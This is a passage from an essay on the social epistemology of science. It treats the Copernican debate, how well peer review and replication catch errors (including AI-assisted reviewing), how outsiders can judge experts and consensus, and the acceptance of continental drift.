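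- apparent diameter of the star = D/d
- annual shift of the star = E/d

Dividing the first by the second removes the distance:

D/E = apparent diameter / annual shift

Tycho measured the brightest stars as about 2 arcminutes wide. If such a star shifts by less than 2 arcminutes as the Earth circles the Sun, it must be wider than the Earth's orbit. Tycho thought he would have noticed a shift of 1 arcminute, so the star would have to be at least twice as wide as the orbit. By the figures in Graney's *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (2011), that minimum width is about 440 times the Sun's diameter. In Tycho's own system, with the stars just beyond Saturn, the same star would be about 80 per cent as wide as the Sun.

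The Copernicans accepted the calculation. Rothmann argued that such stars were not absurd, because a great king deserves a great palace and God is infinitely great. Kepler gave a better reply in 1606 (translated in Graney 2018, *Of Mites and Men*). He pointed out that Saturn travels about 300 German miles an hour in Copernicus's system, but would have to travel more than two million an hour in Ptolemy's to circle the Earth in a day. He found a huge universe at rest easier to believe in than such speeds.

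This left each side with something hard to believe. But Tycho had measured the apparent width of the stars, and the Copernicans could not yet explain what was wrong with his measurements.

### Riccioli's review of the evidence

Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer in Bologna, reviewed the whole dispute in his *New Almagest* (1651), discussing 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against it. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney 2011) shows that he did not decide the question by counting arguments, as later writers mockingly claimed. He thought there were good answers to all 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and to most of the 77 against it. Only two of the 77 were religious, and he dismissed both. His case against the Earth's motion relied mainly on the size of the stars and the behaviour of falling and flying objects.

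Through a small telescope, a star looks like a round disk. Riccioli measured these disks by comparing them with a scale drawing of Jupiter. According to *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010), Riccioli had colleagues repeat the measurements and described the method so that others could do the same. He found that Sirius, the brightest star, was 18 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute), far less than Tycho's figure. But the telescope would also have revealed a much smaller annual shift than the naked eye could detect, and still nobody had seen one. The width of the disk and the largest shift that could have gone unnoticed had both shrunk by a similar factor, so the calculated size of the stars was still enormous.

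Galileo thought he had solved the problem by measuring still smaller disks. He argued that a faint star looked 2,160 times narrower than the Sun, so if it was the same size as the Sun, it must be 2,160 times as far away. But a star at that distance would shift by about 3 arcminutes during the year, which Tycho could have seen without a telescope.

Riccioli's other main argument was against the Earth's daily rotation. Galileo had pointed out that people in a closed cabin cannot tell whether their ship is moving steadily or standing still. Riccioli saw that the Earth's rotation, by contrast, should be detectable. The top of a tower is further from the Earth's axis than its base, so it moves faster, and a ball dropped from the top should land slightly to the east. A cannonball fired northwards should also veer east. Riccioli believed that the best gunners could put a shot straight into the muzzle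 of an enemy's cannon, so they would have noticed the deflection.

He was right that these effects should exist, but he greatly overestimated how easy they would be to see. If air resistance is ignored, a ball that falls for t seconds lands to the east by about:

⅓ × ω × g × t³ × cos(latitude)

Here ω is the Earth's rate of rotation, about 0.000073 radians per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In 1679 Isaac Newton suggested to Robert Hooke that a fall of 20 or 30 yards might be enough to show whether the Earth rotates. At the latitude of London, a ball falling 30 yards would land about 2 millimetres to the east. Hooke tried the experiment without success, and Ferdinand Reich first detected the deflection convincingly in the 1830s.

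### What the Church did

In 1616 the Catholic Church declared the Earth's motion contrary to scripture and suspended Copernicus's book pending corrections. In 1633 the Inquisition found Galileo "vehemently suspected of heresy" for his *Dialogue*, made him renounce the theory and put him under house arrest for the rest of his life. These measures stopped Catholics from openly defending the theory, but they cannot explain why so few astronomers had accepted it before 1616.

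Earlier, the Lutherans Melanchthon and Tycho had objected to a moving Earth on scriptural as well as physical grounds. But Tredwell and Barker say that reconciling the theory with the Bible was not a major problem for its supporters before 1610. Rothmann, a Protestant, and Zúñiga, a Catholic, both argued that the Bible describes the heavens in everyday language.

Historians disagree about Riccioli's motives. Graney thinks that the scientific arguments persuaded him, while Edward Grant holds that biblical and theological ones were decisive. As a Jesuit, Riccioli was not free to conclude that the Earth moves. His verdict was weak evidence for anyone else because he would have had to give it whatever he found. His measurements and arguments did not have this weakness, because other astronomers could check them, and some did.

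### What changed astronomers' minds

Kepler had joined Tycho in 1600, and after Tycho's death he used Tycho's observations to work out the orbit of Mars. One promising model still put Mars as much as 8 arcminutes from where Tycho had seen it. Earlier astronomers would not have noticed such a small error, but Kepler trusted Tycho's observations and gave up the model. In 1609 he announced that Mars moves in an ellipse, a slightly flattened circle, and speeds up as it approaches the Sun. He published new tables of planetary positions in 1627, and *A Kepler's note on secular inequalities* (2014) describes their agreement with Tycho's data as excellent.

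Accurate tables did not prove that the Earth moves. A follower of Tycho could have kept Kepler's ellipses and let the Sun carry them all round the Earth. But in 1619 Kepler published another pattern. If *a* is a planet's average distance from the Sun, measured in Earth–Sun distances, and T is its period in years, then:

T² = a³

For Jupiter, *a* is 5.2 and T is 11.9, so *a*³ and T² are both about 141. The Earth fits the same pattern if it is a planet. In Tycho's system it is only a coincidence that the Sun's path round the Earth has exactly the size and period of a planetary orbit between those of Venus and Mars.

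Newton explained the pattern in 1687 with his law of gravity, which is very hard to reconcile with Tycho's system. The Earth's gravity keeps the Moon in an orbit that takes about 27 days. The Sun is about 390 times as far away, so if the Earth's gravity alone kept the Sun in orbit, each orbit would take about 570 years.

Historians differ slightly on when opinion changed. Danielson and Graney write that a growing majority of scientists accepted heliocentrism by the time of Hooke, who admitted in 1674 that nobody had yet found a certain proof either way. Owen Gingerich credits Newton's physics with persuading astronomers. These views are compatible if the majority began to form before 1687 and Newton then won over most of the rest. Nobody polled astronomers, so the date can only be approximate, but both accounts put the shift well over a century before anyone measured parallax.

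The objection about the size of stars had also begun to weaken. In the early 1660s, readers learned of Jeremiah Horrocks's observation that stars vanish all at once when the Moon passes in front of them. Edmund Halley used this observation in 1720 to argue that the disks were an illusion. The Moon moves across the sky by about half an arcsecond per second, so a star 4 arcseconds wide should take about seven seconds to disappear. Christiaan Huygens had reported in 1659 that stars shrink to points when seen through smoked glass. But the astronomer John Flamsteed was not convinced, because he thought the soot blocked all but a few thin rays (Graney and Grayson 2010, *On the telescopic disks of stars*). According to *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (Graney 2023), some respected astronomers still believed in the giant stars well into the eighteenth century.

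George Airy explained the disks in 1835. Light is a wave, and it spreads out slightly as it passes through a round opening, so even a point of light produces a small disk. Airy calculated that a bright star seen through an opening with a radius of *a* inches appears to have a radius of about 1.97/*a* arcseconds. Graney thinks that Riccioli used an opening about a quarter of an inch in radius. This would make a bright star look roughly 16 arcseconds wide, close to the 18 that Riccioli measured for Sirius. Riccioli had accurately measured a disk that his telescope produced.

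More direct evidence of the Earth's motion came from the search for parallax. *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars* (Timberlake, 2012) recounts how failed attempts to detect it led to the discovery of a different effect, the aberration of starlight, which James Bradley announced in 1729. Someone running through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forwards, and an astronomer on a moving Earth has to tilt a telescope in the same way. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres per second and light at about 300,000, so the tilt is about 1/10,000 of a radian, or 20 arcseconds. Its direction changes as the Earth goes round the Sun. Unlike parallax, which is greater for nearer stars, aberration does not depend on a star's distance. Anyone who still believed in a stationary Earth would have had to suppose that all the stars moved in step with the Sun every year.

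Friedrich Bessel finally measured stellar parallax in 1838, for the faint star 61 Cygni. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) gives his result as 0.314 arcseconds, which put the star about ten light-years away. By convention, parallax is half the total annual shift, so the star appeared to move by about 0.63 arcseconds, roughly a hundredth of the smallest shift Tycho could have detected. Astronomers had been sceptical of Wilhelm Struve's earlier result for Vega because they had heard so many false claims of parallax. *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (2020) re-analysed Bessel's data and confirmed his result. Gingerich remarks that nobody celebrated in 1838, because astronomers had long regarded heliocentrism as settled.

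### Who knew that the Earth moved

In 1540 Rheticus seems to have believed, correctly, that the Earth moves. But on the traditional analysis of knowledge he probably did not know it, because his justification was too weak. He relied largely on the theory's harmony, and a similar taste for harmony led Kepler to his false theory about the regular solids. Accepted physics also gave Rheticus a serious reason to doubt that the Earth could move. Maestlin's argument from the comet resembles a Gettier case, because he reached a true conclusion by reasoning from spheres that do not exist.

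Kepler had much better reasons by the 1620s, and he plausibly knew that the Earth moves around the Sun. He had an accurate account of the planets' motions and a pattern that the Earth shared with them. He depended on Tycho for the observations, as Hardwig's physicists depend on their colleagues, but he did not need Tycho's agreement. Someone might still deny that he knew, since he had not fully answered the objection about the stars. He had come to think that telescopes showed stars as points, but careful observers saw disks.

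Longino, who requires claims to survive criticism, could say that Kepler's had not yet done so. This seems more reasonable than it did for Mendel, because nobody could yet answer some strong objections to Kepler's claims. But it is the objections themselves that count against Kepler, and they would have given him just as much reason for doubt if he had thought of them alone on an island.

Kusch could say that Rheticus and Copernicus formed a tiny community and granted each other the status of knowing. But Tycho's followers could then have granted each other the same status for their belief that the Earth stands still. Kusch can call each belief justified by its own community's standards, but it is hard to accept that both beliefs were knowledge.

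Danielson and Graney defend Copernicus's opponents by comparing them with physicists in 2011, who refused to believe an experiment that seemed to show particles travelling faster than light. The physicists turned out to be right, unlike Tycho, but both had good reasons. Internalists should call Tycho justified in rejecting Copernicus's theory, since he reasoned well from the best measurements anyone had. Reliabilists can probably agree, because careful measurement and sound geometry usually lead to the truth.

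It is less clear that Tycho and Riccioli were justified in believing that the Earth stands still. They had strong evidence against a rival theory, but that theory might have been wrong in its details and still right that the Earth moves. Hooke's view in 1674, that nobody had found a certain proof either way, was a fairer summary of the evidence. After Newton, and certainly after Bradley, an astronomer who understood their work could no longer reasonably believe that the Earth was at rest.

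By Niiniluoto's definition, the Earth's motion became part of scientific knowledge when astronomers accepted it, probably in the late seventeenth century. Longino might give a similar date, since by then the theory had survived serious criticism. But some good objections still lacked full answers, and the Church had restricted what Catholic astronomers could say.

Westman remarks that many people now believe in the Earth's motion only because parents and teachers told them about it. A reliabilist can say that these people know it, because what their teachers say goes back to evidence such as Bradley's and Bessel's. Rheticus learned the theory from Copernicus, but neither of them had evidence that good.

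## How well peer review and replication catch errors

Astronomers argued about the Earth's motion for more than a century before most accepted it, but today a new result usually appears in a journal after two or three reviewers have spent a few hours reading the paper. Longino requires claims to survive criticism, and for many published claims peer review is the only organised criticism they ever get. So it matters how often reviewers notice mistakes, and how often other people notice them later.

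### What referees check

A researcher sends a manuscript to a journal, and an editor who thinks it suitable asks two or three specialists, called referees or reviewers, to assess it. They are usually unpaid and anonymous. They judge whether the methods are sound and whether the findings are new and important, and the editor uses their reports to decide whether to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. Referees normally work from the manuscript alone. They do not repeat the experiment and seldom redo the analysis, often because they do not have the data. They may not even check the mathematics. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 reviewer form for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Three of the five answers that reviewers could choose from to rate their confidence included the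 words "Math/other details were not carefully checked".

### Planted errors

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) measured what referees miss by planting errors in three papers and sending all three to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors of method. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 per cent. Some then received training, face to face or from a self-teaching package, but it made little difference, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors.

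Some reviewers may have stopped looking after finding three serious flaws, since these were reason enough to reject a paper. But this cannot explain the whole result, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that could favour one treatment. Over 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40 per cent of the rest.

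In the earlier example, Crusoe caught 30 per cent of the errors in his 1,000 results, and an independent checker caught 80 per cent. The BMJ reviewers caught about the same share of errors as Crusoe. Three reviewers who each caught 30 per cent independently would together catch about 66 per cent, but real reviewers probably do worse, since some errors are hard for everyone to see.

Mistakes also survive peer review in real articles. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of psychology journals in which 18 per cent of the published statistical results were wrongly reported. Anyone with a calculator and the right formula could have found many of these errors.

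### The same papers, two committees

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203, or 23 per cent. They accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average, so if they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One committee picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

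This does not mean that the committees missed errors in half of the papers they accepted. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed, 48 per cent of the answers said that the paper was a borderline case that could have gone either way. In other cases, the committees disagreed about how valuable the work was or how serious its limitations were. Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

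score = quality on which reviewers agree + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

After they removed the effect of leniency, the other two parts contributed almost equally to the differences between scores, so about half of the variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Reviewers outside machine learning also often disagree. An analysis of 45 studies from many fields, cited by Aczel and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reviewers in the natural sciences agreed no more than those in the humanities.

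In some cases, however, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose the papers with the most references would agree perfectly.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how often other researchers had cited the papers from 2014. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to later citations. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than truth, so we can infer little from these results about how many accepted papers were correct.

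If acceptance by a committee made a claim knowledge, many researchers would owe their knowledge to luck in which reviewers they got. Kusch can avoid this conclusion by requiring acceptance by a wider community, but members of that community often trust a paper because it has passed review.

### Repeating the studies

A referee can judge only what is in the manuscript, but repeating a study can reveal that the result was a fluke even if the manuscript contained no visible mistake. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published psychology studies. According to The New York Times (2026), the new results matched the originals only 39 per cent of the time. Nosek later worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and they reproduced fewer than half of the results.

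In April 2026, a much larger project, SCORE, reported attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). The team counted a replication as successful if its effect was in the same direction as the original and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5 per cent of the time. By this test, 49 per cent of the papers replicated. About 10 per cent gave a significant result in the opposite direction, and most of the rest showed no clear effect. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. Twelve other definitions of success gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent.

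Many false findings can be published even if every researcher is competent and every referee is careful. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. Their studies detect 80 of the 100 real effects, but 5 per cent of the 900 wrong ideas, or 45, also give a significant result by chance. If journals publish only significant results, 45 of the 125 published findings, or 36 per cent, will be false. No referee could tell which ones by reading them, because the failed studies needed to judge them stay unpublished. Journals do seem to filter results in roughly this way. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the reported results were significant.

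A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The replications were large enough to detect effects as big as the original ones almost every time, but many real effects may be smaller. With the typical sample of 545 people, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65 per cent of the time. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be a real effect of that size or no effect. A successful replication then raises the probability that it is real from 50 to about 96 per cent, while a failure lowers it to about 26 per cent. But a replication may also succeed because it repeats the original mistake, for example by using the same faulty questionnaire.

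The SCORE teams also checked findings without collecting new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got exactly the published result for 54 per cent and at least roughly the same result for 74 per cent. In another part of the project, at least five analysts independently chose how to analyse the data from each of 100 papers. About three quarters of these analyses led to the original conclusion, and nearly all the others were inconclusive.

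These figures do not show that half of all published science is wrong, because the projects did not test physics or chemistry and many journals have since begun to require authors to share their data. Readers can also do better than trusting everything a journal publishes. Two groups of people who assessed findings for SCORE correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate about three quarters of the time. Three automated methods developed for the project did not do so consistently.

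### AI as a referee

Many referees now use AI language models. In a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, 53 per cent of reviewers said they used AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). The figure was 77 per cent in China and 31 per cent in North America (NISO, *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers*, 2026). Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21 per cent of the reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated (cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, 2026).

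Some conferences forbid this, but reviewers do not always comply. At ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, the organisers put hidden marks in the manuscripts to detect AI use. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that in about 1 per cent of all reviews, reviewers broke a rule against AI that they had explicitly accepted. The organisers rejected 497 papers in response.

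AI can also help people write better reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 of a system that read reviews and suggested how to make vague comments more specific, clear up misunderstandings and remove rude remarks. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, compared with 9 per cent in the control group. In 100 comparisons involving reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 times. The papers' acceptance rates did not change significantly. The system was not designed to find new errors in the papers.

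*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Their AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. Human reviewers still assessed every paper, and the AI gave no scores. In a voluntary survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones for identifying technical errors. Among the reviewers and more senior committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had raised concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21 per cent disagreed. But 49 per cent agreed that it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Respondents complained that the AI gave too much attention to minor issues and judged the importance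 of papers poorly.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 papers, each altered to contain one weakness. It found 64 per cent of the weaknesses, while a model simply asked for a review found 43 per cent. The system's rate is about twice that of the BMJ reviewers, but the comparison is loose, because the papers came from a different field and a language model had planted the errors. The test included no human referees and did not measure how often the system criticised something that was correct. Still, AI reviewers evidently catch some errors that human referees miss. The AAAI reviews date from 2025, and newer models would probably catch more.

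An AI review is most useful as an addition to human ones. If three referees all consult the same model, their reports may agree because they share a source, as the two residents' reports of snow did when the second copied the first. An editor would then have less evidence than the three reports seem to provide.

### Reputation and the risk of exposure

Hull argued in 1988 that scientists stay honest because they fear for their reputations, which they need to get grants and find collaborators. He also pointed out that faked results harm everyone who builds on them, while stealing credit mainly harms the person who deserved it. Scientists therefore have a selfish reason to expose fakes. Hull thought these rewards and punishments were enough to make research reports trustworthy.

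This works only if cheats think they are likely enough to be caught, and how likely is enough depends on the penalty. Suppose a scientist gains one unit of benefit from a faked result if nobody finds out, and loses ten if somebody does. Faking then brings a net gain, on average, whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by John Ioannidis and others showing that scientists rarely attempt replications and that contradicted results often stay in circulation. Harsher penalties could compensate for a low risk of exposure. With a penalty of a hundred units, faking would bring a net gain only if the risk was below about 1 per cent. But harsh penalties might also make people more reluctant to admit honest mistakes.

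Reputation does less to prevent honest mistakes, because people who do not know they are wrong do not fear being caught. It can even make matters worse. Tyner and colleagues note that research culture rewards new and interesting findings and discourages correcting errors.

Hull's argument works best when other scientists badly want to use a result. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. This promised almost unlimited cheap energy, so laboratories around the world immediately tried to reproduce it. Within months, most physicists concluded that the effect was not real. The chemists sincerely believed in it, and rivals exposed the mistake without having to suspect fraud. Wakefield's claim about vaccines and autism took far longer to expose.

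Using a result can also expose errors in it. After Bradley discovered the aberration of starlight, astronomers had to allow for it whenever they measured a star's position precisely. If he had been wrong, their corrected measurements would have stopped agreeing. Suppose three referees each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw in a paper. If their chances are independent, all three will miss it about 34 per cent of the time. If twenty other teams then build on the paper, each with a 10 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, the referees and teams will all miss it only about 4 per cent of the time.

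Other teams test a result when they rely on it in a way that would go wrong if it were false. Merely citing it in an introduction does not test it, however many teams do so. Rivals are especially useful because they want to find mistakes and may not share the original team's assumptions. A result that has survived years of such use deserves much more confidence than one that has only passed review. Bird's Dr N., whose published discovery everyone forgot, had only a journal's acceptance. N. could still have known that the discovery was real, but a reader who had seen only the article would have had much weaker grounds for believing it.

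## When outsiders can rely on experts and their agreement

Scientists can often test a rival's result by trying to use it, but a juror who hears two engineers blame a crash on different parts cannot test their claims this way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone in this position could reasonably believe one expert over the other. He assumed that the outsider has no time to master the subject and no confidence in her own opinions about it. Non-reductionists defend a general right to trust speakers, but this does not help her, because it covers both engineers and she cannot believe both.

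Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replied that an outsider who lacks two experts' reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. The outsider can look at how the two argue, what other experts think, what credentials each has, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before.

### Choosing between two experts

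The juror cannot judge most of the engineers' technical premises. But she can notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warned that quick, fluent answers may only mean that a lawyer has coached the witness well. The side that is right may also lack an answer to some objections. Someone who judged astronomers this way in 1600 might have sided with Tycho, because the Copernicans had no good reply to his argument about the size of the stars.

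The agreement of other experts is useful only if they would have been less likely to agree with a mistake. Let X stand for one expert's believing a hypothesis H, and Y for a second expert's believing it too. The strength of their combined evidence is:

P(X and Y given H) / P(X and Y given not-H) = [P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

The last factor is the rate at which the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the rate when the first is wrong. A guru's devoted follower agrees either way, so the factor is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence, like the resident who copied a report of snow. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80 per cent of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. But if a colleague examines the first expert's reasons and endorses 90 per cent of his correct conclusions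 and 30 per cent of his mistaken ones, her agreement triples the odds in favour of H, even though she got the idea from him.

Five experts who each contribute a factor of 3 multiply the odds by 243, but a leader who contributes a factor of 3 and has a hundred devoted followers multiplies them only by 3. Goldman therefore denied that creationists would become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. He also pointed out that experts who never consult each other may have learned the same mistake from the same teachers.

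The formula also matters for the sociology of science. On Kitcher's reading, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar held that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists. If that were so, scientists would be no more likely to agree on a true hypothesis than on a false one, so their agreement would not be evidence that a hypothesis is true.

Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that Goldman puts too much weight on independence, because people who divide up the work and criticise each other usually do better than people working alone. Goldman can accept this, since his formula counts a colleague's agreement as further evidence if the colleague has checked the claim. But when 99 physicists sign an article, an outsider should treat it as one well-supported report rather than 99 separate ones.

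A degree or a professional licence shows that established experts approved of someone's training, so it is only as reliable as their own expertise. Astrologers, for example, can issue diplomas without being able to predict events. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but that the evidence for their expertise was poor.

Outsiders can often find out who paid an expert. Goldman describes a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An outsider therefore learns little when a company's analysis contains no criticism. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might pay mainly for analyses of their better drugs. Outsiders find it harder to allow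 for interests when both experts have them, or when a whole field exaggerates its results to attract money.

Goldman thought that past success might be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today cannot judge a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. An expert whose predictions keep turning out right is unlikely to be guessing, especially when many answers were possible. Outsiders can then place some trust in people whom that expert trains or recommends.

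This partly answers Coady's objection that nobody can trace their trust in experts back to their own observations. Someone who has seen several eclipses occur when predicted has first-hand evidence about astronomers' reliability. But jurors cannot look up a witness's earlier cases, and nobody can yet check a forecast for the next century. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should abandon Goldman's version of the problem. When most of the relevant experts agree, an outsider may not need to choose between two individuals.

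### When knowledge explains a consensus

Miller thinks that an outsider may infer that a claim is true from a consensus if shared knowledge is the best explanation of why the experts agree. The outsider must first rule out three other explanations. The experts may have been right by luck, a shared bias or misleading evidence may have led them all to the same mistake, or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller illustrates the third with John Beatty's research on a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. The geneticists who wrote it disagreed about safe doses but hid this, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject.

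Miller sets three conditions, which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. The experts mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence.
2. Several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. The people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

The consensus that smoking causes lung cancer meets all three. Doctors share criteria for diagnosing the disease. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. They later found the same link by following thousands of British doctors for years. Other researchers produced tumours in mice with tobacco tar and identified chemicals in smoke that cause cancer. Doll smoked until his own results persuaded him to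 stop. In 1999 the cigarette company Philip Morris, which had disputed the link for decades, publicly acknowledged that medical opinion overwhelmingly accepted it.

The document that governments agreed on at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo fails the first condition. According to a study Miller cites, delegates could all accept terms such as "reproductive rights" because each could interpret them differently. To show why the third condition matters, Miller imagines several kinds of research all indicating that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer, and an outsider then learning that tobacco companies paid for all of it.

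Aviezer Tucker thought outsiders could rely on a group's agreement if the group was large, nobody had coerced it, and its members shared no bias or interest that could explain the agreement. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller replies that different influences can push people towards the same conclusion. Leaders of the world's orthodox religions, for example, disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Jacob Stegenga argues that a community can do without social diversity if it assesses the evidence rigorously enough. Even if he is right, an outsider cannot tell how rigorous the assessment was. It should reassure her if people who wanted to reject the evidence accepted it.

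A consensus does not have to be unanimous. If each of 100 specialists has an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them will accept it is less than 1 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 will is about 99 per cent. Complete agreement in a large field may be a sign that someone is silencing critics. If a consensus fails Miller's conditions, the claim may still be true and well supported, but the agreement adds nothing to the evidence for it.

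### Oreskes on why science deserves trust

In 2007 the historian Naomi Oreskes defended the consensus on climate change by pointing to strengths of the theory itself, such as successful predictions and evidence of many kinds. Miller objects that these strengths would count just as much if only a minority of scientists accepted the theory, so the argument does not depend on the consensus.

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes emphasized the community more. Drawing on Longino, she argued that a consensus deserves trust if people with varied perspectives have examined the claim by different methods and have seriously considered dissenters' objections. An outsider can accept this without accepting Longino's view of what knowledge is.

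Oreskes gives the example of Edward Clarke, a Harvard doctor who claimed in 1873 that higher education damaged women's ability to have children because study used up energy their bodies needed. He based this on a handful of cases. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women in American medicine, collected answers from 268 women and found little support for the related belief that women needed to rest during menstruation. An outsider in 1873 could not have assessed Clarke's physiology, but could have noticed that nearly all the doctors who endorsed such claims were men.

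### Solomon and continental drift

Solomon thinks philosophers overrate consensus. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argued that scientists favour theories for many reasons, including successful predictions, ambition, ideology and the influence of their teachers. In her view, a community is working well if influences other than evidence roughly balance out and each theory attracts support in proportion to its success with the evidence. If two theories each explain something the other cannot, scientists should disagree. They should reach a consensus only when one theory has all the successes, which she thinks is rare.

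Continental drift is a good test of this view. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and later moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile, turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. Wegener's opponents explained such fossils by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk. But continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so it was hard to see how a land bridge could have sunk.

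Most geologists rejected continental drift, especially in the United States. Wegener had suggested that the tides and a force connected with the Earth's rotation moved the continents. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued, correctly, that these were far too weak. Wegener also thought that measurements of longitude showed Greenland moving away from Europe by as much as 36 metres a year. The real figure is about 2 centimetres, so almost all the movement he reported was measurement error. Oreskes, who wrote a history of the dispute, argues that American geologists also objected to his method. They thought a scientist should weigh several hypotheses against each other, and Wegener seemed to be collecting evidence for one he already believed.

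Continental drift had supporters elsewhere. In South Africa, Alexander du Toit compared the rocks of Africa and South America in detail and found many more matches. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism around 1930, in which heat makes the rock beneath the continents circulate slowly and carry them along.

Most geologists changed their minds in the 1960s, mainly because of evidence from the sea floor. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field has reversed many times. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards, recording each reversal as a pair of stripes, one on either side. The latest reversal happened about 780,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from a ridge at 4.5 centimetres a year, rock from that time should now be about 35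 kilometres from it:

780,000 × 4.5 cm ≈ 35 km

In 1966, scientists analysed a survey of a ridge in the Pacific and found that the magnetic stripes on its two sides were almost mirror images. The stripes' widths also matched reversals of the Earth's magnetic field that other scientists had dated using lava on land. The next year, Lynn Sykes showed that earthquakes on the faults that cut across ocean ridges moved the rock in the direction the new theory predicted. By about 1970, most geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of large moving pieces.

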